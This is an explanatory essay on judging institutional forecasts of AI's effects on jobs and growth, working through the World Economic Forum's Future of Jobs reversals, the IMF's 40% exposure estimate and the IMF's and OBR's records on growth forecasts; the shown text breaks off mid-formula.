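# How much AI policy should trust institutional forecasts that reverse within two years

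## What institutional forecasts of AI's impact claim, and what counts as a reversal

International organisations, statistical agencies, business forums, budget offices and central banks publish estimates of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs and economic growth. Governments use them to plan training, taxes, welfare and regulation. Some of the best-known estimates have changed sign quickly. In April 2023 the World Economic Forum published *The Future of Jobs Report 2023*, in which employers expected 69 million new jobs and 83 million lost ones by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. About twenty months later, the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* projected 170 million new jobs and 92 million lost ones by 2030, a net gain of 78 million.

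Suppose a labour minister had read the 2023 number as a warning about AI and set up a retraining fund in response. In January 2025, the minister would have needed to know what the two numbers measured before either trusting the new one over the old one and closing the fund, or ignoring the new one as uninformative.

Employers in the 2023 survey blamed the net loss mainly on slow growth, supply shortages, more expensive inputs and the rising cost of living, so the first number was not an estimate of AI's effect. They expected AI to add jobs on balance, with half of the organisations expecting job growth and a quarter expecting losses. The later editions also cover far more than AI. In *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026), the Forum put the net gain at 89 million jobs by 2032, of which AI accounts for 0.4 million.

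### Who publishes the numbers

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, publishes growth forecasts for most of the world's economies, and its staff also publish research on AI and work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, does much the same for fewer economies. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment by industry and occupation ten years ahead. Budget offices, such as the US Congressional Budget Office, forecast growth because tax revenue depends on it. Central banks forecast growth because they set interest rates with future inflation in mind.

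These institutions' forecasts differ in how soon anyone can check them. A budget office that is too optimistic about next year's growth will usually see the shortfall in tax receipts within a couple of years. The World Economic Forum asks large companies what they expect in five years' time, and by then it has published newer editions of its report.

### Five kinds of number

News reports often give all of these numbers the same verb ("AI will..."), although the issuers commit themselves to very different things.

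A forecast is a statement of what the issuer expects to happen by a stated date. If the IMF forecasts 3% world growth for next year, readers can compare that figure with the outcome. Much of what officials say about AI doesn't quite meet this definition. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI's boost to growth "could be" about half a percentage point a year for the next ten years. She gives a size and a period, but "could" leaves open how likely she thinks that boost is.

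A projection states what would happen if listed assumptions held, whether or not the issuer expects them to. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), the BLS put US employment at 176.2 million jobs in 2035, up 5.9 million from 2025. Its statisticians described these numbers as "not intended to be a forecast". The projections assume full employment in 2035, which ties the number of jobs to the number of people in the labour force. The total therefore could not show a wave of unemployment caused by AI, even if the statisticians expected one. Policymakers nonetheless use the projections to decide on training and funding, and many in practice treat them as forecasts.

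A scenario is a projection under one chosen set of assumptions, which the issuer often picks because the result would be bad, without judging it likely. Georgieva's October 2026 post describes one, with no probability attached, in which a market correction cascades through a heavily indebted AI industry and the losses spread across borders. Issuers use the term inconsistently, and the BLS calls its ten-year projection "a potential scenario".

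An employer survey collects companies' expectations, which the issuer then scales up. The World Economic Forum's 2023 survey covered 803 companies with 11.3 million workers, and its headline concerned 673 million jobs, so each worker at those companies represented about sixty jobs. The Forum also described its 2025 totals as an extrapolation from respondents' predictions. Companies probably know their own hiring plans for the coming year well, but they know less about the fifth year, and the survey cannot include companies that do not yet exist. *The future of jobs in the age of AI, sustainability and deglobalization* (2023), the Forum's article on the 2023 edition, describes the purpose of forecasting under such uncertainty as "not to generate firm predictions" but to help people prepare for several possible futures.

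An exposure estimate is the share of jobs whose tasks AI could assist or perform. By itself, it implies nothing about job losses. Readers mistake it for a forecast more often than any other kind of estimate, and the IMF's 40% figure is the best-known example.

### The IMF's 40%

Georgieva (January 2024) wrote in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* that almost 40% of global employment is exposed to AI. The number came from *Gen-AI*, a staff paper by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), who calculated it in four steps.

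They began with an existing index by the economists Felten, Raj and Seamans. It matches 10 applications of AI, such as recognising images, against 52 human abilities, and weights each match by how much an occupation relies on that ability. According to the BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which draw on the same index, paid online survey respondents judged the matches, and the data date from 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

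Cazzaniga and colleagues then divided occupations at the median score and called the upper half "high exposure". They divided this half again by how strongly society is likely to insist on a human in the job. Judges score high on this and telemarketers score low. Few people would accept rulings from unsupervised software, so AI would probably help judges more than replace them. The team then applied these labels to International Labour Organization (ILO) employment data for 142 countries to calculate each group's share of employment.

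| Country group | High exposure, AI more likely to help | High exposure, AI more likely to replace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| Emerging markets | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| Low-income countries | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Because occupations are divided at the median, half of them count as highly exposed by construction, and the only finding is how many people work in that half. The claim is that about 40% of the world's workers do. If AI became much better at everything and every occupation's score rose in step, the ranking would stay the same and so would the 40%. Cazzaniga and colleagues warned that their measures are relative and static, leave out the speed of adoption, and ignore any new demand for labour that higher productivity might create. The estimate has no target date and no number of jobs lost, so no outcome could show it to be wrong as it could a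 forecast.

The problems arose in the retelling of the study. Georgieva had written in 2024 that about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies might benefit, that in the most extreme cases some of the others "may disappear", and that the net effect was "difficult to foresee". Toh's CNN report, *'Jobs may disappear'*, put the extreme case in its headline beside the 40% figure. The retelling also somewhat overstated the study's authority. The IMF published it as a staff discussion note, with a disclaimer attributing the views to Cazzaniga and colleagues, not to the IMF.

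At the IMF and World Bank meetings in Bangkok in October 2026, Georgieva used the number again and called AI a "slow-moving tsunami". *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming* (Fore, 2026) reported the IMF's estimate as 40% of jobs "augmented, downgraded, or eliminated", which combines jobs that AI improves with jobs that it abolishes. The headline of allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026) presented the advanced-economy share as the global share, although the article's text gave 40%.

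Three days after the tsunami remark, Georgieva wrote that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment" and that AI had so far had no apparent impact on the job market. Her post linked the 40% to the 2024 study. The next day she told a panel that "the net impact is positive", though she added that many of the new service jobs pay badly (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*). The 40% estimate did not change that week, and it is compatible with a net gain, a net loss or no change in employment. Anyone who took it for a forecast of losses on Monday would have mistakenly recorded a reversal by Friday.

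Exposure estimates also vary with the definition. The ILO's *Generative AI and jobs* (2025) estimated that one in three jobs in high-income countries has some exposure to generative AI, while the IMF's exposure estimate for advanced economies was 60%. The two studies scored different technologies by different methods, so the gap is not evidence that either is wrong. The BLS seems to have learned from this confusion, because when it published its own exposure categories in August 2026, it stated that they are not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, or an estimate of how many workers AI will replace.

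### The terms for judging a forecast

Economists have a few terms for checking forecasts that have a target date. The examples in this table concern an imaginary institute that forecasts its country's job growth every January. For 2024 it forecast 2.3%, and the outcome was 1.6%. For 2025 it forecast 1.9%, and the outcome was 2.0%.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vintage | One dated edition of a forecast that an issuer publishes repeatedly | The January 2025 and January 2026 editions are two vintages |
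| Horizon | The time between publishing a forecast and the date it is about | A January 2026 forecast for January 2030 has a horizon of four years |
| Revision | The change between two vintages for the same quantity and target date | Growth in 2027 goes from 2.0% in one vintage to 1.4% in the next: a revision of −0.6 points |
| Error | The forecast minus the outcome | 2.3 − 1.6 = +0.7 points for 2024, and 1.9 − 2.0 = −0.1 for 2025 |
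| Bias | The average error | (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = +0.3 points, so the institute forecast too high |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | The square root of the average squared error, a measure of typical error size | √((0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 2) = 0.5 points |
| Naive benchmark | A simple rule that a useful forecast should beat | Repeating a past average of 1.8% gives errors of +0.2 and −0.2, an RMSE of 0.2, and beats the institute |
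| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 events given a 70% chance, about 70 should happen; if 50 do, the probabilities were too high |

An issuer can have no bias and still have a large RMSE. If its errors are +5 and −5, they average to zero, but its RMSE is 5 and its forecasts are useless for most purposes. Two years are also far too few to judge any issuer by, and the imaginary institute may have been unlucky.

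### Revision and reversal

A reversal is a change of sign or policy message between two headline numbers, even if they measure different things. A revision is a change between two forecasts of the same quantity for the same date. In 2023 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, and in 2025 it forecast a net gain of 78 million by 2030. This was a reversal, but we can't calculate a revision from it because the target dates differ.

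The pool of jobs also changed. In 2023 the Forum worked from 673 million jobs in 45 economies. For the 2025 edition, Worktech Academy's *Jobs market set for major disruption says World Economic Forum* gave the 170 million new jobs as 14% of current employment and the 92 million lost jobs as 8%, which implies a pool of roughly 1.2 billion. Both headlines could come true, because employment in the smaller pool could fall until 2027 while employment in the larger one rose strongly by 2030. Neither date has arrived, so the error in either headline can't be measured yet.

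A reversal alone is not good evidence of a forecaster's competence, though critics may take it as proof that the forecasters know nothing and defenders as proof that they follow the evidence. A forecaster who goes from −0.2% to +0.3% has reversed on a revision of half a percentage point, which ordinary news could justify. A revision from +4% to +1% is six times as large but is not a reversal. When the expected effect is small compared with the usual error, both competent and incompetent forecasters will cross zero fairly often. A new sample of companies or a new method can also flip the sign when nothing in the world has changed.

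Stability alone is not a reason to trust a forecast either. The IMF's 40% estimate stayed the same through almost three years of rapid AI progress, but the method Cazzaniga and colleagues used would have kept it near 40% under almost any course that AI took.

The net figure was less useful to the minister with the retraining fund than the headlines suggested. Retraining is for people who lose their jobs, and the number of jobs that employers expected to disappear rose from 83 million to 92 million between the two editions, even as the net figure turned positive. As a share of the jobs covered, it fell from about 12% to 8%. Whether the fund should have grown or shrunk depends on which of those changes came from employers' expectations and which from the larger pool of jobs covered.

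## Finding out why a headline number changed

The table below lists seven kinds of reason why two editions of a forecast can differ, and only the last is that the forecasters learned something about the world. It helps to check the other six first, because anyone who starts by looking for an explanation in the news will find one that fits. For example, inflation fell and AI improved a great deal between early 2023 and January 2025, and either could be mistaken for the cause of a change that came from a new questionnaire.

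| Check | What to ask about the two vintages |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Do both numbers measure the same thing, such as net jobs, jobs lost or jobs exposed? |
| Target date | Do they concern the same year, and look equally far ahead? |
| Population covered | Do they include the same countries, industries and kinds of worker? |
| Method | Did the issuer ask the same questions and do the same sums? |
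| Input data | Did the same sort of companies answer, and which official statistics did the issuer use? |
| Assumptions | What did the issuer fill in where it had no data? |
| Real news | What had the forecasters learned in between? |

Issuers usually put the explanation for a changed number in a method appendix. They could save readers from searching for it by running the old survey answers through the new method and publishing the result beside the new forecast. Any difference between the two would come from the new answers.

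### Six editions of the jobs forecast

The World Economic Forum has published six editions of its *Future of Jobs* report. Numbers of jobs and workers are in millions, and "implied" marks a number calculated from other numbers in the same edition.

| Edition | Period | Created | Displaced | Net | Workers covered | Net share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–2020 | 2.0 | 7.1 | −5.1 | about 1,860 | −0.3% |
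| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 | about 1,160 (implied) | +5% |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 | 1,330 or 1,700 (implied) | +1% |
| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 673 | −2% |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 1,180 | +7% |
| 2027 | 2027–2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 | about 1,500 (implied) | +6% |

The sign changed three times in five steps, so the reversal of 2025 was nothing unusual for this series.

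The first edition, *The Future of Jobs* (2016), covered 15 economies with about 1.86 billion workers. Two years later the outlook was far better, which the Forum's team attributed to businesses having a better sense of the opportunities in new technology, WRAL TechWire reported. But expected job losses also rose, from about 0.4% of the workers covered to about 6.5%. Greater optimism would not explain that increase, so the Forum had almost certainly changed how it counted.

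The size of the 2018 pool can be calculated from other numbers in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018). The surveyed companies had 15.1 million workers, and expected to lose 0.98 million jobs and gain 1.74 million. The Forum scaled this up to large firms worldwide, excluding agriculture, and got 75 million jobs lost and 133 million gained. Both totals are about 76 times the survey figures, which implies a pool of 1.16 billion workers. The Forum called the result "one set of estimates" from a range and advised caution. The headline of its article, *Machines will do more tasks than humans by 2025* (2018), gave 58 million net new jobs without qualification.

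The headline figure in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) was a net gain of 12 million jobs, with 97 million gained and 85 million lost. Employers expected declining roles to shrink from 15.4% to 9% of their workforce and emerging roles to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%, a loss of 6.4 percentage points against a gain of 5.7. On any single pool of workers, this would be a small net loss. To produce the report's totals, the loss must apply to a pool of 1.33 billion workers and the gain to a pool of 1.70 billion. There may be a good reason for using two pools, for example if emerging roles are more common in industries with more workers. Still, the net gain seems to have come from the scaling rather than from the employers' answers.

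### How survey answers become millions of jobs

In the 2023 and 2025 editions, the Forum asked companies which roles they expected to grow or shrink, and by how much. It combined the answers for each role into one percentage. Then it took the ILO's count of employees in the matching occupation, multiplied the two, and added up the results:

net change in jobs = (growth of role 1 × workers in role 1) + (growth of role 2 × workers in role 2) + ...

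In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), employers expected the number of AI and machine learning specialists to grow by 40%, which came to 1 million jobs because only about 2.5 million people had that role. They expected the number of assembly and factory workers to fall by only 5%, but this came to about 2 million jobs because some 40 million people do that work. A small percentage change in a very common job can therefore affect the total more than a large change in a less common one, so the total depends heavily on what companies think about a few very common jobs, including jobs that few of these companies offer.

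The role sizes are also partly guesswork. The ILO sorts workers into a few dozen broad groups, while the Forum's list of roles is much more detailed. Where one ILO group matched several roles, the 2023 team divided the workers according to how often respondents had picked each role. If many companies mentioned data entry clerks, the Forum's estimate of their number went up.

### From minus 14 million to plus 78 million

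The method appendices of the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) and of the 2023 edition show how much changed between the two.

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | November 2022 to February 2023 | May to September 2024 |
| Companies | 803, with 11.3 million workers | 1,043, with 14.1 million workers |
| Smallest companies targeted | 100 employees | 500 employees |
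| Most roles a company could name | 6 growing, 6 declining, 6 stable | 10 growing, 5 declining, 5 stable |
| How companies gave the change | Each group's share of the workforce now and in 2027 | Each group's share now, and its expected growth or decline |
| Workers in the ILO data | 820 million | 2.76 billion, including an estimate for China |
| Workers in roles with enough answers | 673 million (82%) | 1.18 billion (43%) |

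Both editions measure much the same thing, the jobs that companies expect to add or cut for structural reasons, leaving out people who change employer. The target date moved from 2027 to 2030, but the Forum described the period as five years in both editions, so a longer period can't explain the change of sign.

The next check is the population, and converting to percentages adjusts for its size. The 2023 forecast was −14 million out of 673 million, or −2.1%, and the 2025 forecast was +78 million out of 1.18 billion, or +6.6%. A larger pool alone can't explain that swing of 8.7 percentage points. Roughly half of it came from expected losses falling from about 12% to 8%, and the rest came from expected growth rising from the World Economic Forum's 2023 figure of 10.2% to 14%.

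The mix of people in the pool matters more. The 2023 job counts left out China, India and Indonesia because the ILO lacked detailed data on them, although companies operating there influenced the percentages. The 2025 counts included China. The kind of worker counted also seems to have changed. In 2023 the Forum cited an ILO estimate of 1.74 billion employees worldwide, and 3.28 billion workers of all kinds. Two years later, its pool of "employees" was 2.76 billion. The world did not gain a billion employees in two years, so the later pool probably includes many people who work for themselves, such as small farmers.

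This would help to explain the largest item in the 2025 gain, farmworkers, who accounted for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs. The role employs more than 200 million people (World Economic Forum), so each percentage point of growth that respondents expected added at least 2 million jobs to the headline number. In 2023, farmworkers were not among the fifteen roles with the largest gains or the fifteen with the largest losses, and the Forum warned that its survey under-represented the organisations that employ agricultural workers. Raising the target size to 500 employees is unlikely to have brought in many farms.

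Without the farmworkers, the 2025 gain is 43 million jobs among roughly 980 million workers, or 4.4%. Farmworkers explain between a quarter and a third of the swing, depending on whether they are also removed from the pool of workers, but they don't explain why a loss became a gain. The farm number also changed in the next forecast. Gibson (2026) reported in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* that agricultural workers gain 12 million jobs in the 2027 edition. If the two labels cover the same people, the gain outside farming rose from 43 million to 77 million between editions with similar headline numbers.

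The 2023 loss depended just as much on one group. Employers expected 26 million fewer jobs for cashiers, secretaries, data entry clerks and other clerical staff, and without those losses the headline would have been a gain of 12 million. In 2025 employers still expected the largest losses in clerical jobs. The headline changed because the Forum counted a different amount of growth in other jobs.

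#### The new questions

Part of that growth probably comes from the questionnaire. In 2023, companies gave the current share of their workforce in each group of roles and the share they expected in 2027. The World Economic Forum calculated growth from the change in shares, as its *User Guide* describes. This method misses growth that is even across a whole company, because the shares stay the same.

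Suppose a company has 100 staff: 20 clerks, 20 analysts and 60 people in roles it calls stable. In five years it expects to have 120: 18 clerks, 30 analysts and 72 people in the stable roles. Under the 2025 questions, it reports 2 fewer clerks and 10 more analysts, a net gain of 8 jobs. Under the 2023 questions, it reports the same plan as clerks falling from 20% to 15% of staff and analysts rising from 20% to 25%, a net change of zero. Some companies may have read the 2023 question differently, but where companies gave shares of their future workforce, the old method left out general expansion and the new one included some of it.

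The Forum also changed how many declining roles a company could name. In 2023 the limit was the same as for growing roles. In 2025 a company could name ten growing roles but only five declining ones, because the Forum no longer let companies name small, specialised roles as declining, though they could still name them as growing. It's hard to say how many jobs this added, because the Forum weights roles by their size in the world economy, and a role that is small inside one company can be very large elsewhere.

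The samples also differ. The 2025 survey had 240 more respondents than the 2023 one, so at least 240 of its companies were new, and the true number may be far higher. Companies that expect to grow might be more willing to answer a survey about the future of jobs, but the two appendices don't show whether any such bias grew or shrank.

The main new assumption is that China's workers do the same mix of jobs as workers elsewhere. The ILO's occupational data did not cover China, so the Forum scaled up its figures for the rest of the world. This enlarges gains and losses by the same proportion, so it could not have changed the sign of the net change. But some of the 78 million jobs are Chinese jobs for which the Forum had no occupational count.

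#### What is left for the news

Part of the change probably reflects an improvement in the economy. Companies answered the 2023 survey after the highest inflation in almost 40 years, and after real wages worldwide had fallen by 0.9% in the first half of 2022 (World Economic Forum). They expected the rising cost of living to destroy more jobs than it created. In the 2025 edition, employers expected it to create 4 million jobs and displace 3 million. That net gain of 1 million is a small part of the overall net gain of 78 million.

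New information about AI also lowered the forecasts for some roles while the headline number rose. In 2023, employers expected moderate growth for graphic designers. In 2025, they were just outside the ten fastest-declining roles, which the Forum linked to generative AI's growing ability to do knowledge work. Someone who took the positive headline number to mean that employers had stopped worrying about AI would have missed this change.

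Without the farmworkers, about 6.5 points of the 8.7-point swing remain. The new way of asking about growth, the extra slots for growing roles, the different companies and countries, and the better economy could all have contributed. Nobody outside the Forum can divide the remainder between them using the published numbers. My best guess is that the changes in method caused a good deal of it, since two of them favoured growth by design.

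### How little of the headline concerns AI

In the 2025 edition, employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. The net gain of 2 million is under 3% of the headline number. The World Economic Forum counted robots and autonomous systems separately, with an expected net loss of 5 million jobs. Combining the two categories gives a net loss of 3 million. Whether AI adds or removes jobs in this edition therefore depends on whether robots and autonomous systems, such as self-driving lorries, count as AI.

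The net effect of AI is smaller still in the 2027 edition, at 0.4 million jobs out of 89 million. The World Economic Forum attributed 28 times as many, 11.2 million, to growing working-age populations, although only 24% of employers had named population growth as an important trend. Most of the headline number reflects population growth and the need for food and nursing.

The net effect is near zero because employers expect AI to create about as many jobs as it displaces. Gibson put the figures at about 19 million created and 18 million displaced. Expected displacement by AI had thus doubled from 9 million in the 2025 edition, while the net effect shrank. As a share of the workers covered, displacement rose from about 0.8% to 1.2%. Expected displacement is the most relevant number in either edition for a minister deciding on a retraining fund for people who lose their jobs to AI, but the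 headline number gives only the net effect.

### Why nobody can score the expired forecasts

The headline numbers in the first three editions can't be checked against what happened, even though the periods they cover are over. No statistical agency counts jobs displaced by "macrotrends", the Forum's word for broad forces such as new technology, ageing and climate change.

Agencies count how many people work in each occupation, and many also count hires, dismissals and vacancies. They don't record how many people would have worked in each occupation without a given trend. If a supermarket chain installs self-checkouts and cuts 300 cashiers during a recession, official statistics don't show how many of those cuts were due to the machines and how many to the recession. If the chain would otherwise have hired 100 more cashiers, the statistics don't include those lost jobs either.

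A rise in total employment between 2018 and 2022 would not confirm the forecast of 58 million net new jobs, because employment usually rises with the population. The 2018 forecast also covered only large firms outside agriculture, and a pandemic began halfway through the period. Without a measured outcome, we can't calculate the forecast's error, and without errors we can't calculate bias or RMSE. The Forum has therefore published this forecast for ten years without building a track record for its headline number.

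Some of the World Economic Forum's smaller forecasts are easier to check. Employers it surveyed in 2018 estimated that machines did 29% of the hours spent on work tasks, and expected 42% by 2022. In its survey around the start of 2023, employers put machines' share of tasks at 34%. The reported share had therefore risen by about 5 percentage points, rather than the expected 13. The samples differed and both estimates are employers' impressions, but the forecast was much too high.

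The next forecast of this kind can't be checked because the World Economic Forum changed its question. In 2020, employers expected machines to do 47% of tasks by 2025. By then, the new question had employers report that technology mainly did 22% of tasks, people mainly did 47%, and a combination of both did 30%. The forecast was far too high if the combined tasks count as human work, and slightly too low if they count as machine work.

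Forecasts for single occupations are the most promising. Anyone with access to national labour force surveys will be able to check whether the number of data entry clerks fell by 2027, but not whether AI caused the decline.

### When only the method changed: 47%, 9% and 14%

The *Future of Jobs* reports changed in so many ways at once that the effect of method is hard to isolate. Three estimates of how many jobs machines could take over provide a better example.

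*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. An algorithm then learned which features went with these judgements, such as how much an occupation needs originality, persuasion or finger dexterity, and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne called anything above 70% high risk. They suggested that automation might take "perhaps a decade or two" but did not forecast how many jobs would disappear, so the 47% is an exposure estimate by the definitions used here.

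Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at 9% in an OECD working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016). They kept the 70% threshold and started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, but applied them to individual workers, using a large international survey in which people described their work. This matters because people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only about a quarter of them did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. The 9% was an average for 21 countries, and the estimate for the United States alone was the same.

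In 2018 the OECD published a third estimate, 14%, in Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini's *Automation, skills use and training*. They went back to the 70 hand-judged occupations, matched them to the survey data in finer detail, and covered 32 countries. Their estimate for the United States was 10%.

Comparing only the US estimates, which are 47%, 9% and 10%, removes the difference in countries. Nearly all of the fall from 47% came from looking at what individual workers do instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. News about technology can't explain it, because all three estimates rest on the same judgements about what machines could do, which one group of researchers made before 2013.

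The threshold matters almost as much. Nedelkoska and Quintini found that another 32% of jobs had a 50% to 70% probability of automation. With a threshold of 50%, their estimate would have been 46% instead of 14%, almost exactly the number that the OECD's work had seemed to refute.

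## How accurate official growth forecasts have been

Unlike the job forecasts, growth forecasts have a track record. Statistical agencies measure gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, so anyone can compare a growth forecast with the outcome. This record matters for AI because most estimates of AI's economic effect are amounts to add to ordinary growth, and governments will budget using the total.

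It helps to judge an issuer's record separately at each horizon. When the IMF forecasts a country's growth for the current year in October, its economists have usually seen figures for at least half of that year, so a small error shows little skill. Averaging such forecasts with five-year ones would make the five-year ones look more accurate than they are. The RMSE at each horizon should also be compared with that of a naive forecast, such as the country's past average growth. For a country that grows by about 2% every year, an RMSE of half a percentage point could be worse than the past average would have achieved.

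### The IMF's forecasts for 2004 to 2017

Every April and October, the IMF publishes growth forecasts in its *World Economic Outlook* for the current year and the next five, covering almost all of its 190 member countries. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) compares the forecasts for 2004 to 2017 with the outcomes. For each year's outcome, it uses the figure the IMF published in October of the following year, because agencies keep revising GDP for years and later changes in measurement would otherwise count as forecast errors.

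The team also left out years they considered essentially unpredictable. They dropped country-years with wars that killed at least 100 people per million, natural disasters that did damage worth over 3% of GDP while the economy shrank, or the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They dropped Ireland in 2015, when multinational companies moved intellectual property there and GDP jumped. They also dropped 2009, the worst year of the global financial crisis, for every country.

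The table gives the results for what remained. The RMSE is for the median country in each group, in percentage points of annual growth.

| Forecast | RMSE, advanced economies | RMSE, emerging and low-income economies | Bias, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, for the same year | 0.7 | 1.2 to 1.5 | 0.1 too low |
| April, for the next year | 1.8 | about 2 | close to zero |
| October, two years ahead | about 1.8 | about 2 | 0.3 too high |
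| October, three to five years ahead | about 1.8 | about 2 | 0.5 too high |

An RMSE of 1.8 points is large for a rich country. If the IMF forecasts 2% growth and its errors follow a bell curve, growth will fall below 0.2% (near-stagnation) or above 3.8% (a boom) about one time in three.

In advanced economies, the IMF's April forecasts of the next year's growth have errors more than twice as large as its October forecasts for the current year. The increase is smaller in other economies, and in both groups errors then stay about the same out to five years. This is probably because IMF economists know little about the second or fifth year in particular, so their forecasts for both are close to an estimate of the country's normal growth rate.

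The comparison with a naive benchmark supports this reading. Celasun and colleagues took each country's average past growth, as known when the IMF made its forecast, and calculated a ratio:

U = sum of the IMF's squared errors ÷ sum of the past average's squared errors

The statistic U compares the IMF's forecast errors with the errors from simply predicting past average growth, and a value below 1 means the IMF did better. For three quarters of countries, U was below about 0.4 for current-year forecasts made in October and below about 0.6 for those made in April, so the IMF's economists clearly improved on the past average. The past average was more accurate than the IMF's April forecasts of the next year in about a quarter of all countries and roughly half of the advanced economies. It was also more accurate than the IMF's forecasts three to five years ahead in close to half of all countries.

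This ratio also changes which forecasts look good. Among emerging and low-income economies, fuel exporters had by far the largest errors, with a median RMSE of about 3.7 percentage points for forecasts three to five years ahead. Their growth rises and falls with the price of oil, so the past average is a very poor guide, and the IMF beat it by a wider margin there than elsewhere.

The typical bias at longer horizons is small in any single year, but over five years it adds up to an economy nearly 2% smaller than forecast. For a quarter of countries, forecasts three to five years ahead were too high by more than one percentage point a year. Celasun and colleagues recommended closely scrutinizing any forecast for two to five years ahead that is well above a country's recent average growth. A forecast that includes a large boost from AI would usually meet that description.

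#### Leaving out 2009

Whether to exclude 2009 depends on the purpose. Someone judging whether IMF economists are good at their jobs can reasonably ignore a crisis that almost nobody predicted, but a finance minister deciding how much to rely on a forecast has to count it, because the budget also has to work in years like 2009.

Leaving out 2009 makes a visible difference. If a country had an RMSE of 1.8 points over the other thirteen years, a single miss of 5 points in 2009 would raise it to about 2.2. Celasun and colleagues also reported their main results with 2009 included, and these showed that forecasts made in April for the following year, and all longer-range ones, had become less accurate since 1990–2003 for most advanced economies.

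### Recessions and booms

In 2014, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed the IMF's short-term forecasts from 1990 to 2011 in *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*. April forecasts of the next year's growth were too high by a median of 0.3 percentage points. The median was 6.3 points in recession years and zero in all other years. Forecasts were mostly too high in the 1990s and too low for several years in the mid-2000s. The office concluded that the IMF had no consistent institutional bias.

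Excluding recessions after the fact would improve almost any forecaster's record, since those are the years when growth was lowest. The evaluators got similar results when they removed extreme errors in both directions, which makes their conclusion more convincing, but it applies only to forecasts for the current and next year. At longer horizons, Celasun and colleagues found that forecasts were too high even after dropping 2009, so a few bad recessions can't be the whole explanation.

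Recessions are common enough that a good forecaster should predict some of them. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, counted 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, defining a recession as a year in which GDP fell. Economies were in recession about 12% of the time. The table shows how many of the 153 recessions forecasters missed, meaning they still expected growth. The private forecasts are averages from Consensus Economics, a company that surveys forecasters.

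| Date of forecast | Missed by private forecasters | Missed by the IMF |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 147 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 136 |
| April of the recession year | 69 | 72 |
| October of the recession year | 35 | 40 |

In April of the year before a recession, private forecasters and the IMF both expected growth of about 3%, on average, in the recession year. Private forecasters wrongly predicted a recession in only 8 of the 1,153 years without one, and the IMF did so in 14.

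A rule of never forecasting a recession would have been right in 1,153 of the 1,306 cases. At this horizon, the private forecasters were right in 1,150 and the IMF in 1,145. The rule can't warn of a recession, and the forecasts were hardly better at doing so. The IMF's record looked even worse in a wider count since 1988. Even by the spring of the year being forecast, it was projecting only 111 downturns, under a quarter of those that happened.

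BNN Bloomberg also quoted an economist named Brigden, who found that the IMF had never predicted a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead.

The OECD's record seems to be similar. An and colleagues cite a 2014 review in which two OECD economists, Lewis and Pain, described "a common failing to predict downturns and to predict their size".

Part of the reason may be that forecasters have little to gain from predicting a recession. The Independent Evaluation Office found that IMF economists have to justify a forecast that differs from other people's, and they may expect a false alarm about a recession to be worse for them than wrongly predicting a boom. An official warning could also help cause the recession.

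But forecasters also miss booms, which fear of a false alarm explains less well. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Even in December of a boom year, private forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. Forecasters appear to have trouble with any large departure from normal growth, which would include an economic take-off caused by AI.

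### UK productivity: the same error for years

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official forecasts since 2010. Chancellors use them to check whether their tax and spending plans meet their own budget rules. The most important number in these forecasts is the growth of productivity, or output per hour worked. Raising productivity is also the main way AI could increase economic growth.

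UK productivity growth slowed sharply after the financial crisis, and the OBR kept expecting it to recover. In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025), the OBR acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic. Over ten years, it had lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2% a year to 1.25%. In November 2025, it cut its forecast again, to 0.7% for 2026, rising to 1.0% by 2030, as Moore reported in *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

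Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, explained how a model can repeat an error like this. Many economic models assume that growth returns to a long-run average. In simplified form:

forecast for year h = old average + φʰ × (current growth − old average)

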